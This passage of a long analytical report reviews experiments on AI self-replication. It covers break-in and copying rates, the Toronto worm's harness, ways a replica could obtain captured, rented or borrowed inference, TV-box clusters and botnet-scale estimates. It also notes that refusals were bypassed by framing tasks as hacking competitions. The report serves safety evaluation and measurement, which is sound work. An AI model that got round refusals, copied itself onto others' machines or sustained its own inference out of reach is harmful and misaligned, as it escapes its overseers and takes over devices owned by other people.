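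An agent can be good at breaking into machines and still have a low rate of replication. Claude Opus 4.5, which was tested in both studies, penetrated almost 70% of the Fudan servers and gained full control of Palisade's target in all 37 runs, but it left a responding model in only 6 of those runs.

### Why the separate rates can't be multiplied

Multiplying the break-in rate from one study by the copying rate from another can overestimate how often an agent completes the whole chain. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control in 64% of runs. In Fudan's 2025 test, the best systems copied themselves in 70% of trials when they already had access, and one of them ran on an older and much smaller Qwen model. Multiplying the two rates gives about 45%, but Qwen3.5-122B-A10B completed the whole chain in 19% of Palisade's runs.

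The estimate is too high partly because the copying stage was a different task in the two studies. Fudan's agents had everything they needed in one folder. In Palisade's runs, an agent that had just broken in had to launch a second agent with the right login details, and the second agent had to find the files and move them. Neither a break-in test nor a copying test would normally include the handover between the two agents, where half of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's remaining runs failed.

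The stage rates in Palisade's table multiply to the correct overall success rate because each is measured only on runs that passed the previous stage. The system started the model server in all nine runs that got that far, which doesn't mean that it can always start one. Even if those nine runs were a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 70% to 100%.

The same caution applies to estimates of the effect of fixing one stage. If every agent with full control had started a second agent, and the later rates had stayed the same, there would have been 30 × 12/15 × 9/12 = 18 successes instead of 9, a rate of 38%. But the 15 runs that failed at the handover may have been going badly in other ways, in which case fewer than 18 runs would have succeeded.

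Stages can also happen out of order. GPT-5.1 gained full control of the target in 77 runs but found the model files in 78, because an agent working alone could look for the files on its own machine before it attacked the target. Dividing 78 by 77 gives a success rate of 101%. Researchers who want to use stage rates as probabilities should record when each run reached each milestone and calculate the rates from the individual runs.

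*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) had to rely on separate studies, which pointed in opposite directions. It rates autonomous replication "weakly plausible" based on Fudan's 2025 test and "weakly implausible" based on RepliBench. It describes RepliBench as testing breadth and the Fudan experiment as testing depth, and concludes that neither demonstrated sustained replication across a realistic chain of obstacles.

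### Counting refusals

Refusals were also much more common when the task required a break-in. The models in Fudan's first copying experiment never refused, whereas Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused more than half of Palisade's first-hop runs. Air and colleagues report that the Qwen models often objected to "unauthorized access". The break-in requirement is the obvious candidate explanation, but the two experiments used different models, so it may not account for the whole difference.

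Excluding these refusals gives a success rate of 19% (9 of 47), which is how often the system succeeds when it goes along with the task. This rate suits someone worried about a determined attacker, since Air and colleagues could get past refusals by calling the task a hacking competition or a safety evaluation. Counting the refusals as failures gives 7% (9 of 124), which is how often someone who gives the system one of these prompts and doesn't try again gets a working copy. A developer checking how well refusal training works would want this rate.

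Excluding refusals also changes how the models compare. With refusals excluded, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both succeeded in 33% of runs. Over all runs, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 59 (27%) and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 82 (15%). Qwen3.5-122B-A10B leads Claude Opus 4 by 19% to 6% when refusals are excluded, but only by 7% to 6% over all runs. Opus 4's rate is the same in both cases because it never refused.

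The rate over all runs is less stable than it looks because it depends on how the researchers worded their prompts. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of runs at the first hop, none at the second and 78% at the third. Air and colleagues attribute the high refusal rate at the third hop to the target's name appearing in the prompt, so they introduced another target. Refusing more often because of a name does not make a model less able to replicate.

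Leaving refusals out can also skew the success rate, because the runs in which the model accepted the prompt may have been easier or harder than those in which it refused. If somebody retrained the model to accept every prompt, its success rate might differ from 19%.

Researchers also need a rule for agents that refuse partway through a run. An agent might break into the target and then decline to copy itself, and excluding that run as a refusal would hide a successful break-in. Such exclusions could also inflate the success rate. If the 15 runs that stopped at Palisade's handover were excluded as refusals, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate would rise from 9 of 47 (19%) to 9 of 32 (28%) with no change in its behavior. Researchers should therefore fix the rule before the test starts, publish the total number of runs, and report late refusals by the stage at which they happened.

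## How much of a result is due to the model and how much to the code around it?

In Palisade's experiments, a better harness might have prevented many of the failures at the handover between agents without any change to the model. Guan and colleagues, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow, built a far more elaborate harness and combined it with a fairly small open-weight model to make the computer worm they described in June 2026. Their experiment is the fullest test of an assembled system so far, because in each run the worm had to find machines, break into them, install copies of itself and leave those copies to carry on. The researchers call the harness the enabling factor, but they did not run the comparisons that would show how much it contributed.

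### How the Toronto worm works

Guan and colleagues have not named the model. They say it came out in 2025 and, when compressed, fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. They did not retrain it. Models of this size have known weaknesses as attackers. They repeat approaches that have already failed, lose track of passwords they found earlier and of which machine a connection leads to, and write code with syntax errors. They also have a smaller range of specialised techniques than larger models.

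The harness has features to address each of these problems. It divides an attack into eight phases, from searching the network to launching a copy, and shows the model only the instructions and tools for the current phase. Before the agent can move on, ordinary code checks that it has achieved the phase's goal. For each action, the harness calls the model separately to propose a plan, compare the plan with what has already failed, choose the action, summarise the result, and judge whether the attack is making progress. After several failures in a row, the harness makes the agent try a different weakness or a different machine.

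The harness keeps memory at three levels (the whole operation, each machine and each suspected weakness), so a password the agent finds early is still available dozens of steps later. Ready-made tools handle repetitive work such as moving files, and other code condenses long, messy output into short messages. The harness also adds guidance to the prompt when it is relevant and looks up published weaknesses in a database. Copies on different machines share passwords and reserve targets so that no two attack the same one.

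In the 15 main runs, a pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network did all the inference, because the researchers did not have enough GPUs to equip every copy of the network. These runs therefore did not test whether captured GPU machines could run the model for weaker devices. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* and Clark's *Import AI 467* (2026) both describe the worm as running its language model on machines it has infected. That accurately describes the design, and the researchers did test the step separately. But in the runs that produced the figures for the worm's spread, it always had a working model available.

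### What it did in seven days

The test network had 33 virtual machines: 20 Linux servers and workstations, five Linux machines that stood in for GPU servers, four Windows machines and four small devices such as a printer and a camera. Guan and colleagues planted at least one weakness in every machine, let every machine connect to every other and installed no defensive software. Some weaknesses were documented flaws in particular software versions. Others were general mistakes, such as default passwords or incorrect permissions, for which nobody had published a ready-made attack. Each of the 15 runs began with one agent on one machine and lasted seven days without human help.

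| Stage | Average machines per run | Share of all 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent correctly identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Agent gained administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
| A copy of the agent started running | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm reached 5.1 generations on average and seven in the two longest chains. It spread slowly for a worm, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model.

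The worm sometimes edited its own code, so the researchers logged in to every machine to check for signs of control and running copies rather than relying on the worm's logs alone. The count of identified weaknesses is less certain than the other two counts because another language model judged whether the agent's description matched the planted weakness.

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but it took control of 23.1 of the 33 machines, which is 70.0%. The higher figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of machines whose weakness the worm had identified. A set-up error made one machine impossible to exploit in ten of the runs, but excluding it from those runs raises the share only to about 71%. The replication figure, which The Hacker News (2026) rounds to 62%, is a share of all 33 machines.

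The success rates per attempt need similar care. Across all runs, the agents made 954 attempts on machines. They identified the weakness in 785 attempts, gained administrator control in 346 and started a copy in 306. These counts yield several different rates:

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 44% | Control, among attempts that had identified the weakness (346 of 785) |
| 36% | Control, among all attempts (346 of 954) |
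| 32% | A running copy, among all attempts (306 of 954) |
| About 53% | Control after identifying the weakness, with every machine counting equally |

Guan and colleagues describe the 44% as a success rate "over all attempts", which doesn't match their counts. The 53% lies between the rates they give for documented flaws (52%) and general weaknesses (55%). It is higher than 44% because difficult machines account for many of the failed attempts. The agents succeeded in one of 54 attempts on one machine and in all 15 on another. Counting every attempt equally gives the difficult machine more than three times the weight of the easy one.

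Only 36% of the worm's attempts succeeded, but it took over 70% of the machines because it kept trying, making about 64 attempts per run on 33 machines. The worm's design suggests that this persistence was not mainly due to the model. Left to itself, the model tended to repeat approaches that could not work. The harness forced it to change course, and other copies of the worm returned to machines that earlier attempts had failed to take over. Gary McGraw, head of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a non-profit that works on AI security, instead credited the model, telling Fortune (2026) that a generic open-weight model "just sort of grinds relentlessly, looking for bugs".

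### The case for the harness

Guan and colleagues distinguish between the information a model has and its ability to reason and decide. A small model may work out that a login page has a certain type of weakness, but fail because it doesn't know exactly what to send. A larger model has more of this knowledge in its weights, but a harness can supply the same knowledge to a small model in the prompt. The researchers conclude that "harness design, not raw model capability, is the binding constraint".

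The paper's best evidence comes from three machines whose flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The agents gained administrator control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. On two of them, which had flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, the agents succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts using a single retrieved document with public instructions. The model could not have learned about these flaws in training, so the knowledge almost certainly came through the harness.

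The experiment had no comparison run without the instruction document. It is also unclear how much reasoning the model still had to do once it had the instructions. One of the two Linux flaws has a public attack that works nearly every time, and a simple script that followed the same instructions might have done as well as the agent.

The replication tools are another example of the harness handling a task the model did badly. When the agent tried to set up copies by itself, it consistently made syntax errors, so the researchers wrote tools that package the worm's code, install the software it needs and start the copy. With these tools, the agent launched a copy on 88% of the machines it controlled. The model still had to solve problems when the automatic installation failed, for example because a machine used an unfamiliar package manager. But because people wrote the installer in advance,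 the worm mostly avoids having to set itself up from scratch, which models struggled with in RepliBench. Guan and colleagues don't give a success rate without the tools, so readers can't tell how much of the 88% depends on them.

In one run, the researchers accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm, and the worm spread through the network much faster. They left this run out of their results. It is crude evidence that extra information can make a great difference even when the model stays the same. But an agent that has the passwords no longer needs to break in, so the run doesn't show that a harness can make up for a model's lack of technical knowledge.

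The failures are evidence that the model matters too. In 439 attempts, the agent identified the weakness but did not gain control. About two thirds of these attempts failed because the attack code was malformed or the agent had set up its tools wrongly. Guan and colleagues call the model's coding ability "the primary bottleneck" at this stage.

This statement and their conclusion about harness design could both be true, although the two seem contradictory. With a basic harness, a small model might fail early because it lacks information or loses track of the attack. A better harness would solve those problems, and the model would then fail more often at writing precise code. The system's main limitation therefore depends on which parts its designers have already improved. Gadi Evron, who runs the security company Knostic, described a similar pattern to CSO. He said that harnesses can make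 older models perform as well as newer ones, that new models can then do with a prompt what used to require a harness, and that people respond by building new harnesses.

### Separating the model from the harness

Researchers could address this question directly with a factorial experiment, in which they test every combination of the chosen factors instead of changing one at a time. The smallest useful version pairs each of two models with each of two harnesses and runs all four combinations on the same network. The numbers below are invented to show how this works. Each is the average number of machines that receive a working copy.

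| | Basic harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2 | 20 |
| Larger model | 18 | 24 |

In this example, the full harness adds 18 machines for the smaller model but only 6 for the larger one. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

(24 − 18) − (20 − 2) = −12.

A negative interaction means the harness helps the smaller model more. This would fit Guan and colleagues' argument, since a larger model should already have much of the information the harness supplies. If the harness helped both models equally, or helped the larger one more, it would be doing something other than filling gaps in the smaller model's knowledge.

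The example also shows that the model's share of a result may depend on which factor is changed first. Going from the weakest combination to the strongest adds 22 machines. Improving the harness first adds 18 of them, and then switching to the larger model adds 4. Switching to the larger model first adds 16, and then improving the harness adds 6. Researchers should therefore publish all four results instead of a percentage for each factor.

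Researchers can learn which parts of a harness matter by removing one part at a time and seeing how far performance falls, a method known as ablation. Comparing two complete harnesses doesn't show this. Researchers also need a baseline with no language model.

| Version | What changes | What a much lower score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No long-term memory | The agent keeps only a short log of recent actions | Success depends on keeping track of facts through a long attack |
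| No information lookup | The agent gets no guidance or database of weaknesses | The harness supplies knowledge that the model lacks |
| No replication tools | The agent must install its copy with general-purpose tools | The prepared installer does much of the work of copying |
| No model | A fixed script scans machines, tries known attacks and uses the same installer | The model does something that ordinary automation cannot |

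If researchers ran the memory test by deleting the Toronto harness's memory, they would also disable the step that compares a new plan with past failures, because that step reads from memory. They might then overestimate the value of memory itself. Replacing the memory with a short log would be fairer. They should also test the copies' shared password store separately from each agent's own memory, because some machines in the network open only with passwords from other machines.

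The scripted baseline matters most for deciding whether an AI worm is anything new. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that existing attack software can already automate much of the work, but argue that turning it into a robust worm would take substantial engineering and that fixed programs handle general weaknesses badly. This is plausible, and they could test it by giving a script the same seven days and freedom to retry. If the script matched the agent on documented flaws but failed on default passwords and bad permissions, the model's contribution would be mostly in exploiting the latter.

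Keeping the harness fixed could understate what a stronger model can do. The Toronto team added many features to its harness after seeing how its model failed. A stronger model might not need such narrow instructions, and the harness could even interrupt a good attack by forcing the model to change its approach. One solution is to test each model both in a common harness and in one adapted to it, with the same amount of work going into each adaptation.

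The targets should be new to the people who build the harness, who may otherwise unintentionally build in hints about the test. The agents did better on the three machines with recent flaws than on the network as a whole, and the researchers had not needed to redesign the harness. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers had added documents about the new flaws to the harness's database, so some concern remains.

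Such an experiment is feasible in size. The published diagrams of the 15 runs show between 12 and 27 captured machines, so individual runs vary a good deal. If the ±3.2 that Guan and colleagues give for the average of 20.4 copies is a standard deviation, 15 runs of each version would estimate the difference between two versions to within

2.05 × 3.2 × √(2/15) ≈ 2.4 machines,

with 95% confidence. That is precise enough to detect the large effects in the argument about harnesses. The Toronto team ran its 15 networks side by side, so each extra version with the same model would take about a week on the same hardware. A larger model would need more GPUs or more time per request. Researchers should then report success per attempt as well as machines per week, because a slow model could be skilful and still spread less.

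### What the existing comparisons show

Guan and colleagues do not report any run that used a different model, replaced the model with a script, or removed the memory or the replication tools. Their "ablation study" is a separate test of installing the model on captured GPU machines. It removed the break-in from the task but did not remove any part of the harness.

The researchers compare results with and without Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks. After identifying the weakness, the agent gained control in 53% of cases with Metasploit and 54% without it. But the comparison appears to sort machines by whether Metasploit could be used against them, instead of testing the same machines with and without it. The two groups may have differed in difficulty, in which case the similar rates are weak evidence that the agent would do as well without the tool.

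Other studies have varied the model while keeping the task and tools much the same. Success rates differed enormously between models in both the Fudan group's break-in test and Palisade's runs with successive Claude models. These results suggest that the model matters a great deal when the harness gives it little help, and they are hard to reconcile with any general claim that the model is not the constraint.

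Comparisons between open-weight and company-hosted models are less clear. Air and colleagues conclude that frontier models replicate at substantially higher rates on the same targets. But their experiments used two harnesses, Codex CLI and Qwen Code CLI, and gave only the open-weight models a second agent, so the harness or the second agent may explain some of the difference.

Guan and colleagues cite research on breaking into networks of several machines to show the effect of changing the harness. Singer and colleagues' system, Incalmo, succeeded in 37 of 40 test networks after its designers reorganised it around the stages of an attack. It used large closed models and did not self-replicate, so it supports the general claim that harnesses matter but not the specific claim about small models. Wei and colleagues improved the performance of a 32-billion-parameter model by more than 40% with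 only eight GPU-hours. Their methods included better prompts and further training, so the improvement isn't due wholly to the harness or to the model.

Outsiders can't yet repeat the Toronto experiment with parts removed. Guan and colleagues have withheld the model's name, most of the tools and the code because they fear someone would use them to build real malware. They plan to publish the test network and to let vetted researchers request access to the worm. Other teams could use the network alone to compare their own models and harnesses, but they would need the worm to find out why it succeeded.

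### What a developer can infer from one harness

If a developer puts its model in one harness and the system replicates across a test network, the developer can conclude that the model is capable enough with that much help, at least against similar targets. The targets are an important qualification. An outside expert told Live Science that the Toronto experiment was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment".

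The developer can't conclude that this model is unusually dangerous, because another model of the same size might do equally well in the same harness. Without a scripted baseline, the developer can't tell whether the task needs a language model. The result also doesn't show that the model could replicate without the harness.

How much this last point matters depends on who starts the replication. If a person releases a worm deliberately, the performance of the whole system is the right measure, even if most of its success comes from the harness. A model acting on its own initiative has only the tools people have given it, plus whatever it can find or write. Air and colleagues note that both of their harnesses are open source, so an agent with internet access could download a general-purpose one, but it would still have to build specialised replication tools like Toronto's. The test without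 those tools is therefore more informative about the threat from a model acting on its own.

A failed test supports a much weaker conclusion. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations underestimated small models because they used simple harnesses and isolated tasks. Their own test also gave the worm a week, many targets and repeated attempts, so comparing it with the earlier evaluations does not isolate the effect of the harness. The comparison does show that a developer should not treat failure in a simple harness as proof that a model can't drive a worm.

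A developer who wants to rely on a model's failure as evidence that it lacks the ability should try several harnesses, including at least one that a skilled team has adapted to the model. The developer should report how long they spent adapting it and how the score changed as the team worked. If the score was still rising when the team stopped, other people could probably raise it further, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep trying for as long as they like.

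## Can a replica obtain hardware and keep its own inference running?

A harness needs a model to call. In the Toronto worm's main runs, every copy relied on the same pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network. Switching off that pool would have stopped all the copies, however many machines they had captured. A replica has independent inference if it still works after researchers switch off both its parent and the server that ran the original model, and close every account they set up for the experiment.

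This is a stricter requirement than surviving the loss of the parent, because a copy can also depend on a separate model server or on the researchers' own account with a provider. Switching these supports off one at a time would show which ones the replica needs. Researchers should then switch them all off together, give the replica a fresh task and leave it running for several days. They should also restart its machine at least once, because its model server may not start again by itself.

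### Captured, rented and borrowed

A replica can get its inference in three main ways, and a different party can cut off each of them.

| Source of inference | What the replica has to keep | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Captured hardware | Control of a machine that can run the model | The machine's owner |
| Rented hardware | An open account and money for the bill | The hosting company |
| Borrowed API access | A working login to someone else's account | The account holder or the model's provider |

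In Palisade's experiments, Air and colleagues tested replication on captured hardware by having agents break into a machine and start an inference server on it. The smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, needed only one A100 GPU. The replica didn't have to pay for the hardware, but the hacked machine had to have a datacentre GPU.

A replica that borrows API access can meet the definition of independent inference if the account belongs to someone outside the experiment. It would still depend on a company that can refuse its requests, so researchers should report such cases separately. Closing one account might not stop it. A comment on *Personality self replicators*, an online post about API-based replicators, points out that such a system can switch models almost as easily as it changes its prompt.

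Rented hardware is the hardest case to test, because researchers can't let an agent deceive real companies or spend stolen money. They can build a simulated hosting company instead, as RepliBench did for separate tasks. AISI found that the leading models were consistently good at using the websites and interfaces of such companies. But in an end-to-end test, the replica also has to keep paying for the machine after renting it.

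The simulated company should therefore charge by the hour and stop the machine when the balance reaches zero. Suppose a replica earns *w* dollars an hour, pays *c* dollars an hour in rent and needs *S* dollars to set up a copy. If *w* is greater than *c*, it can afford a copy after

S / (w − c) hours.

In an invented example, a replica that earns $2.50 an hour and pays $2 an hour in rent for its machine takes 100 hours to save the $50 it needs for a copy. If it earns only $1.50 an hour, a starting balance of $50 runs out after 100 hours and the machine stops. The outcome depends heavily on how much simulated customers pay for the replica's work, so researchers should run the test at several prices.

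Identity checks are harder to imitate because real ones may involve documents, phone numbers and video calls. A member of the research team could play the hosting company's staff and refuse applicants who don't meet a written policy. To represent a system with a human accomplice, the researchers should also run a version in which the agent starts with an account that has already passed the check. Comparing the two versions would show how much protection the check gives.

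The researchers can close the replica's account at a random time and record how long the replica takes to start working again, if it ever does. They should also count how many copies share each account, because the total number of copies can be misleading. If a hundred copies share one account, the company could stop them all at once.

### Setting up inference on unfamiliar machines

Zhou and Freeman studied a cheaper kind of captured hardware. In their report of 12 October 2026, they ask whether an AI system could run on poorly secured household devices, such as Android TV boxes and smart ovens. Press accounts sometimes described their findings imprecisely. For example, the Straits Times article *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that small models "could complete the many steps needed for replication", but Zhou and Freeman say only that the models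 can do many of the steps.

In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, the nine included small Nvidia Jetson Nano boards, Apple computers, Xeon servers, a PC with a gaming GPU and two datacentre chips, Google's TPU and AMD's MI300X. These machines need different software, and the makers of the Mirai botnet had to adapt their malware to different hardware themselves.

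The eight-out-of-nine figure counts types of hardware, so it doesn't mean that 89% of attempts succeed. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the same model's success rate began at 45% in a related experiment on passing notes between copies.

Many of Palisade's Claude and GPT runs failed at starting a model server, so it is notable that such a small model could do it on so many machines. But Palisade's task was harder, because its agents had to break into a machine and install a model with 122 billion parameters on it.

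### What fifteen TV boxes can do

In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman's team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, connected them and ran Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. The team, not an agent, distributed the model, so the experiment tested the hardware and did not require an agent to capture anything.

Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for a model of this size. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, used a compressed model with 1 billion parameters, which fits comfortably on a single computer with that much memory. He gave the model a list of three devices it was allowed to control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This is one person's informal trial, but it suggests why a replicator would want to combine several boxes to run a larger model.

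A language model can run across several machines because it consists of a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), each TV box held two layers. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the first box runs its two layers and sends the result to the second, and so on to the fifteenth. The model can begin the next token only after the fifteenth box has finished.

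The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, or one token every 2.6 seconds. Over a day, that comes to

0.39 × 86,400 ≈ 34,000 tokens.

A task that requires the model to write a million tokens would therefore take about 30 days.

Hobbyists have run versions of the same model much faster on old equipment. Findley (2026), in *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, used a server that had no GPU and cost less than $300. Tom's Hardware's *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* reports a test on two discarded datacentre GPUs that together cost about $437.

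| Hardware | Tokens per second | Time to write a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 Android TV boxes | 0.39 | About 30 days |
| One server from 2013, no GPU | 5.2 | About 2 days |
| Two discarded V100 GPUs | More than 70 | Less than 4 hours |

The comparison is rough because the set-ups differed in software and perhaps in how far the model was compressed, but the gaps are large. A replicator that captured one neglected office server would run about 13 times as fast as one using the whole set of TV boxes.

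Splitting a model across boxes also makes it fragile. If one box goes offline, the model stops until another box loads the missing layers. If each box were online 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be online together 86% of the time. At 95% each, the figure falls to 46%. A replicator could keep spare copies of each layer, but each working model would then need more boxes.

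The experiment also benefited from a local network, where messages travel quickly. Boxes in different homes would communicate over the internet. If each of 15 transfers took an extra 50 milliseconds, every token would take 0.75 seconds longer and the speed would fall to about 0.30 tokens a second.

### Why the eight-node result is not self-replication

The experiment closest to replication used eight cloud machines, or nodes, each running an emulated Android device. An agent started with access to the network and had to spread from node to node, transferring files and starting a model server on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight nodes in four of five trials and seven nodes in the other. None of the other open-weight models tested could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed them.

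With only five trials, the success rate is very uncertain. The 95% Wilson confidence interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, runs from about 38% to 96%. GLM-5.2 reached 39 of the 40 nodes across the five trials, but these are not 40 independent results because all the nodes in a trial had the same weakness and the same agent attacked them.

That weakness was a debugging port that accepted connections without a password. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes Zhou and Freeman acknowledging that this made the break-in trivial and the result an upper bound on real-world success. The bound applies only to the system they tested, since a better harness might improve the later steps.

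Even a perfect score would not have shown that GLM-5.2 could replicate itself, because it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the nodes. Switching off that server would have left at most eight devices running Llama, and the experiment gives no reason to think that Llama could have continued the chain.

GLM-5.2 itself couldn't have moved onto cheap TV boxes. Its weights take up a terabyte, so holding them would require at least 250 boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each, and more in practice because the boxes need memory for other things.

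Palisade's Claude agents also installed another company's model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, but this one could sometimes copy itself. A Claude agent could therefore leave behind a system that might continue replicating after Claude was gone. When the parent installs a different model, researchers should test whether that model can do the parent's job.

A small model on a cheap device might work around its limits by asking a larger hosted model for help, combining captured hardware with borrowed API access. The researchers gave the smaller models a way to do this, but Tom's Hardware reports that the models could not use it effectively. Zhou and Freeman's summary, quoted by Saxton, is "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

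### From one replica to two million devices

Zhou and Freeman also estimated how long a model running on TV boxes would take to set up inference on new hardware, based on the measured speed of the boxes and the number of tokens that models had used in the set-up experiments. The estimates were 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B.

The Gemma figures are plausible. At 0.39 tokens a second, a model writes about 100,000 tokens in 71 hours and 211,000 in 150 hours, and an agent could need that many to examine an unfamiliar machine, try several installations and read the errors. The real times would be longer if the estimate counts only the tokens the agent writes, because it also has to process its instructions and the output of its commands.

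These times are consistent with the study's statement that a replicator might have a doubling time of days. Digital Trends shortened this to roughly a day, which is less than the fastest estimate for setting up inference. For Gemma, the doubling time also depends on how much work the agent can reuse, because a complete copy needs 15 boxes. A copy might take little more than the 71 to 150 hours if the agent can solve the problem once and apply the solution to 14 similar boxes, but it takes 15 times as long, or 44 to 94 days, if the agent has to work out every box separately.

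To illustrate the possible scale, Zhou and Freeman considered Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, most of them Android TV boxes. With 15 boxes to each copy of Gemma, a fleet of that size could run

2,000,000 / 15 ≈ 133,000 copies.

Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Kimwolf has more than 1.8 million devices, which would be enough for about 120,000 copies. The difference matters much less than the assumption that every box is online and has enough memory. According to Tom's Hardware, the boxes in the experiment had more memory than many cheap models.

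The 133,000 copies would together produce about 52,000 tokens a second, which Zhou and Freeman equate to roughly 40 of Nvidia's H100 datacentre GPUs. That is five servers with eight H100s each, and it implies about 1,300 tokens a second per GPU. Forty is best read as a maximum, because the calculation uses the speed of machines on a local network and assumes that none fail.

The fleet would also be less useful than 40 H100s for some purposes. It could do many separate jobs at once, such as examining different machines, but each copy would still need a month to write a million tokens. The H100s could finish a single long job much faster.

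Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years of work, even at 28 hours per device. A growing population of agents would share that work. Going from one copy of Gemma to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings. If each doubling took 71 to 150 hours, this would take seven to fifteen weeks. If the agents had to work out every machine separately, it would take two to four and a half years. Both calculations leave out the time needed to find and break into devices, and assume that the population never loses a device.

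A conventional worm can infect tens of thousands of vulnerable machines within minutes, so a criminal who wanted a large botnet quickly would have little reason to use a slow language model for every step. Tom's Hardware suggests combining the two, with ordinary code doing the routine work and a model handling only unexpected situations. Such a system would need far fewer tokens, and most of its machines would not have to run a model.

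Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make". Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) also quotes Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, who worries that a system spread across many devices with no central service might be difficult to contain. Martin is right about the computing power, which is limited and slow. But Li's concern doesn't depend on speed, because a slow system could be hard to remove if enough copies survived.

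### Will small models be good enough by the end of 2026?

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small weight-based replicators "may be possible soon after". The Straits Times overstated the first forecast by reporting it as a prediction that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would only be expected to pass a simplified test.

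The date comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score of general ability. In its simplest form, an extrapolation of this kind gives a waiting time of

(score needed − best score of a small model now) / points gained per year.

Here, a small model has up to about 30 billion parameters. The required score is GLM-5.2's, the only open-weight model to pass the eight-node test. Each part of the calculation is open to question.

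General ability is a reasonable guide to how well a model can replicate, since the Fudan group found that models with higher benchmark scores were better at both copying themselves and breaking into servers. But two models with the same overall score can have different weaknesses. The small models in Zhou and Freeman's experiments had trouble keeping track of long tasks, and a small model might still have that trouble even if it matched larger ones on short questions.

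The score needed also depends on the harness and the targets. Qwen3.6-27B, which is within the 30-billion limit, installed a working copy of itself in a third of the Palisade runs that it did not refuse. Palisade supplied a target with a powerful GPU and wrote the second agent's instructions in advance. Small models can therefore already complete a hop under favourable conditions, and a better harness might let them pass the Android test before they reach GLM-5.2's score. Testing on password-protected devices would raise the score needed.

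A limit on parameters also doesn't guarantee that cheap devices can run the model at a usable speed. Gemma4-26B-A4B uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, while some models of similar size use all of theirs. In the tests on discarded GPUs, a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters generated 24 tokens a second, while a 35-billion-parameter model that uses only about 3 billion per token generated 101. If the first small model to match GLM-5.2 uses all its parameters for every token, TV boxes would probably run it several times more slowly than they ran Gemma.

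New small models have appeared since the forecast. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) describes one from November with 26 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion at a time. Inkling 2 Mini beats the slightly larger Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks, so small models are still improving by that measure. But the first independent test of real coding work ranked it below Qwen because it read the code without editing any files. A blog's account of coding tests is weak evidence about replication. Still, an agent that failed in the same way could examine a new machine without installing anything on it, and a forecast based on benchmark scores would not account for this.

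Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Geo News that the likelihood of AI models spreading autonomously is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Repeating the eight-node test with newer small models would give a firmer answer about whether models can do this. The model should run on the devices it captures, install its own weights and get no help from a larger model. The researchers should also run more than five trials. With 16 successes in 20 trials, the same 80% success rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%.

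## Do descendants inherit useful changes?

The forecast for small models assumes that developers will release better ones. A line of replicas could also improve without new models if each copy passed on what it had learned. Inheritance here means that copies receive changes their parent made. Suppose an agent spends days working out how to run a model on one brand of TV box and writes down the method. Copies that receive the note may set up the next box of that brand quickly instead of having to solve the problem again. Reuse of this kind also made a large difference to the estimated doubling time for Gemma on TV boxes.

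### What a parent can pass on

A change can reach a copy through notes, logs, harness code, settings, prompts or weights. To find out which changes the copy inherited, researchers need to compare a snapshot of the parent taken just before copying with one of the copy taken before its first action.

| Channel | Example of a useful change | Record in the parent | Record in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
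| Notes and logs | A working method for one type of hardware | Full text and length, and which entries the parent wrote itself | Which entries arrived, and whether the copy reads them during its task |
| Harness code | A repaired installation script | Every difference from the founder's code | Whether the changed code arrived and is the version that runs |
| Settings | A memory limit that stops the model server crashing | All values, and the hardware they suit | Which values arrived, and whether they suit the new machine |
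| Prompts | A clearer instruction about what to check first | Exact wording | Exact wording, including anything missing or rephrased |
| Weights | Further training that reduces mistakes | A digital fingerprint of each weight file, and scores on fixed questions | The same fingerprints and scores, and any extra compression |

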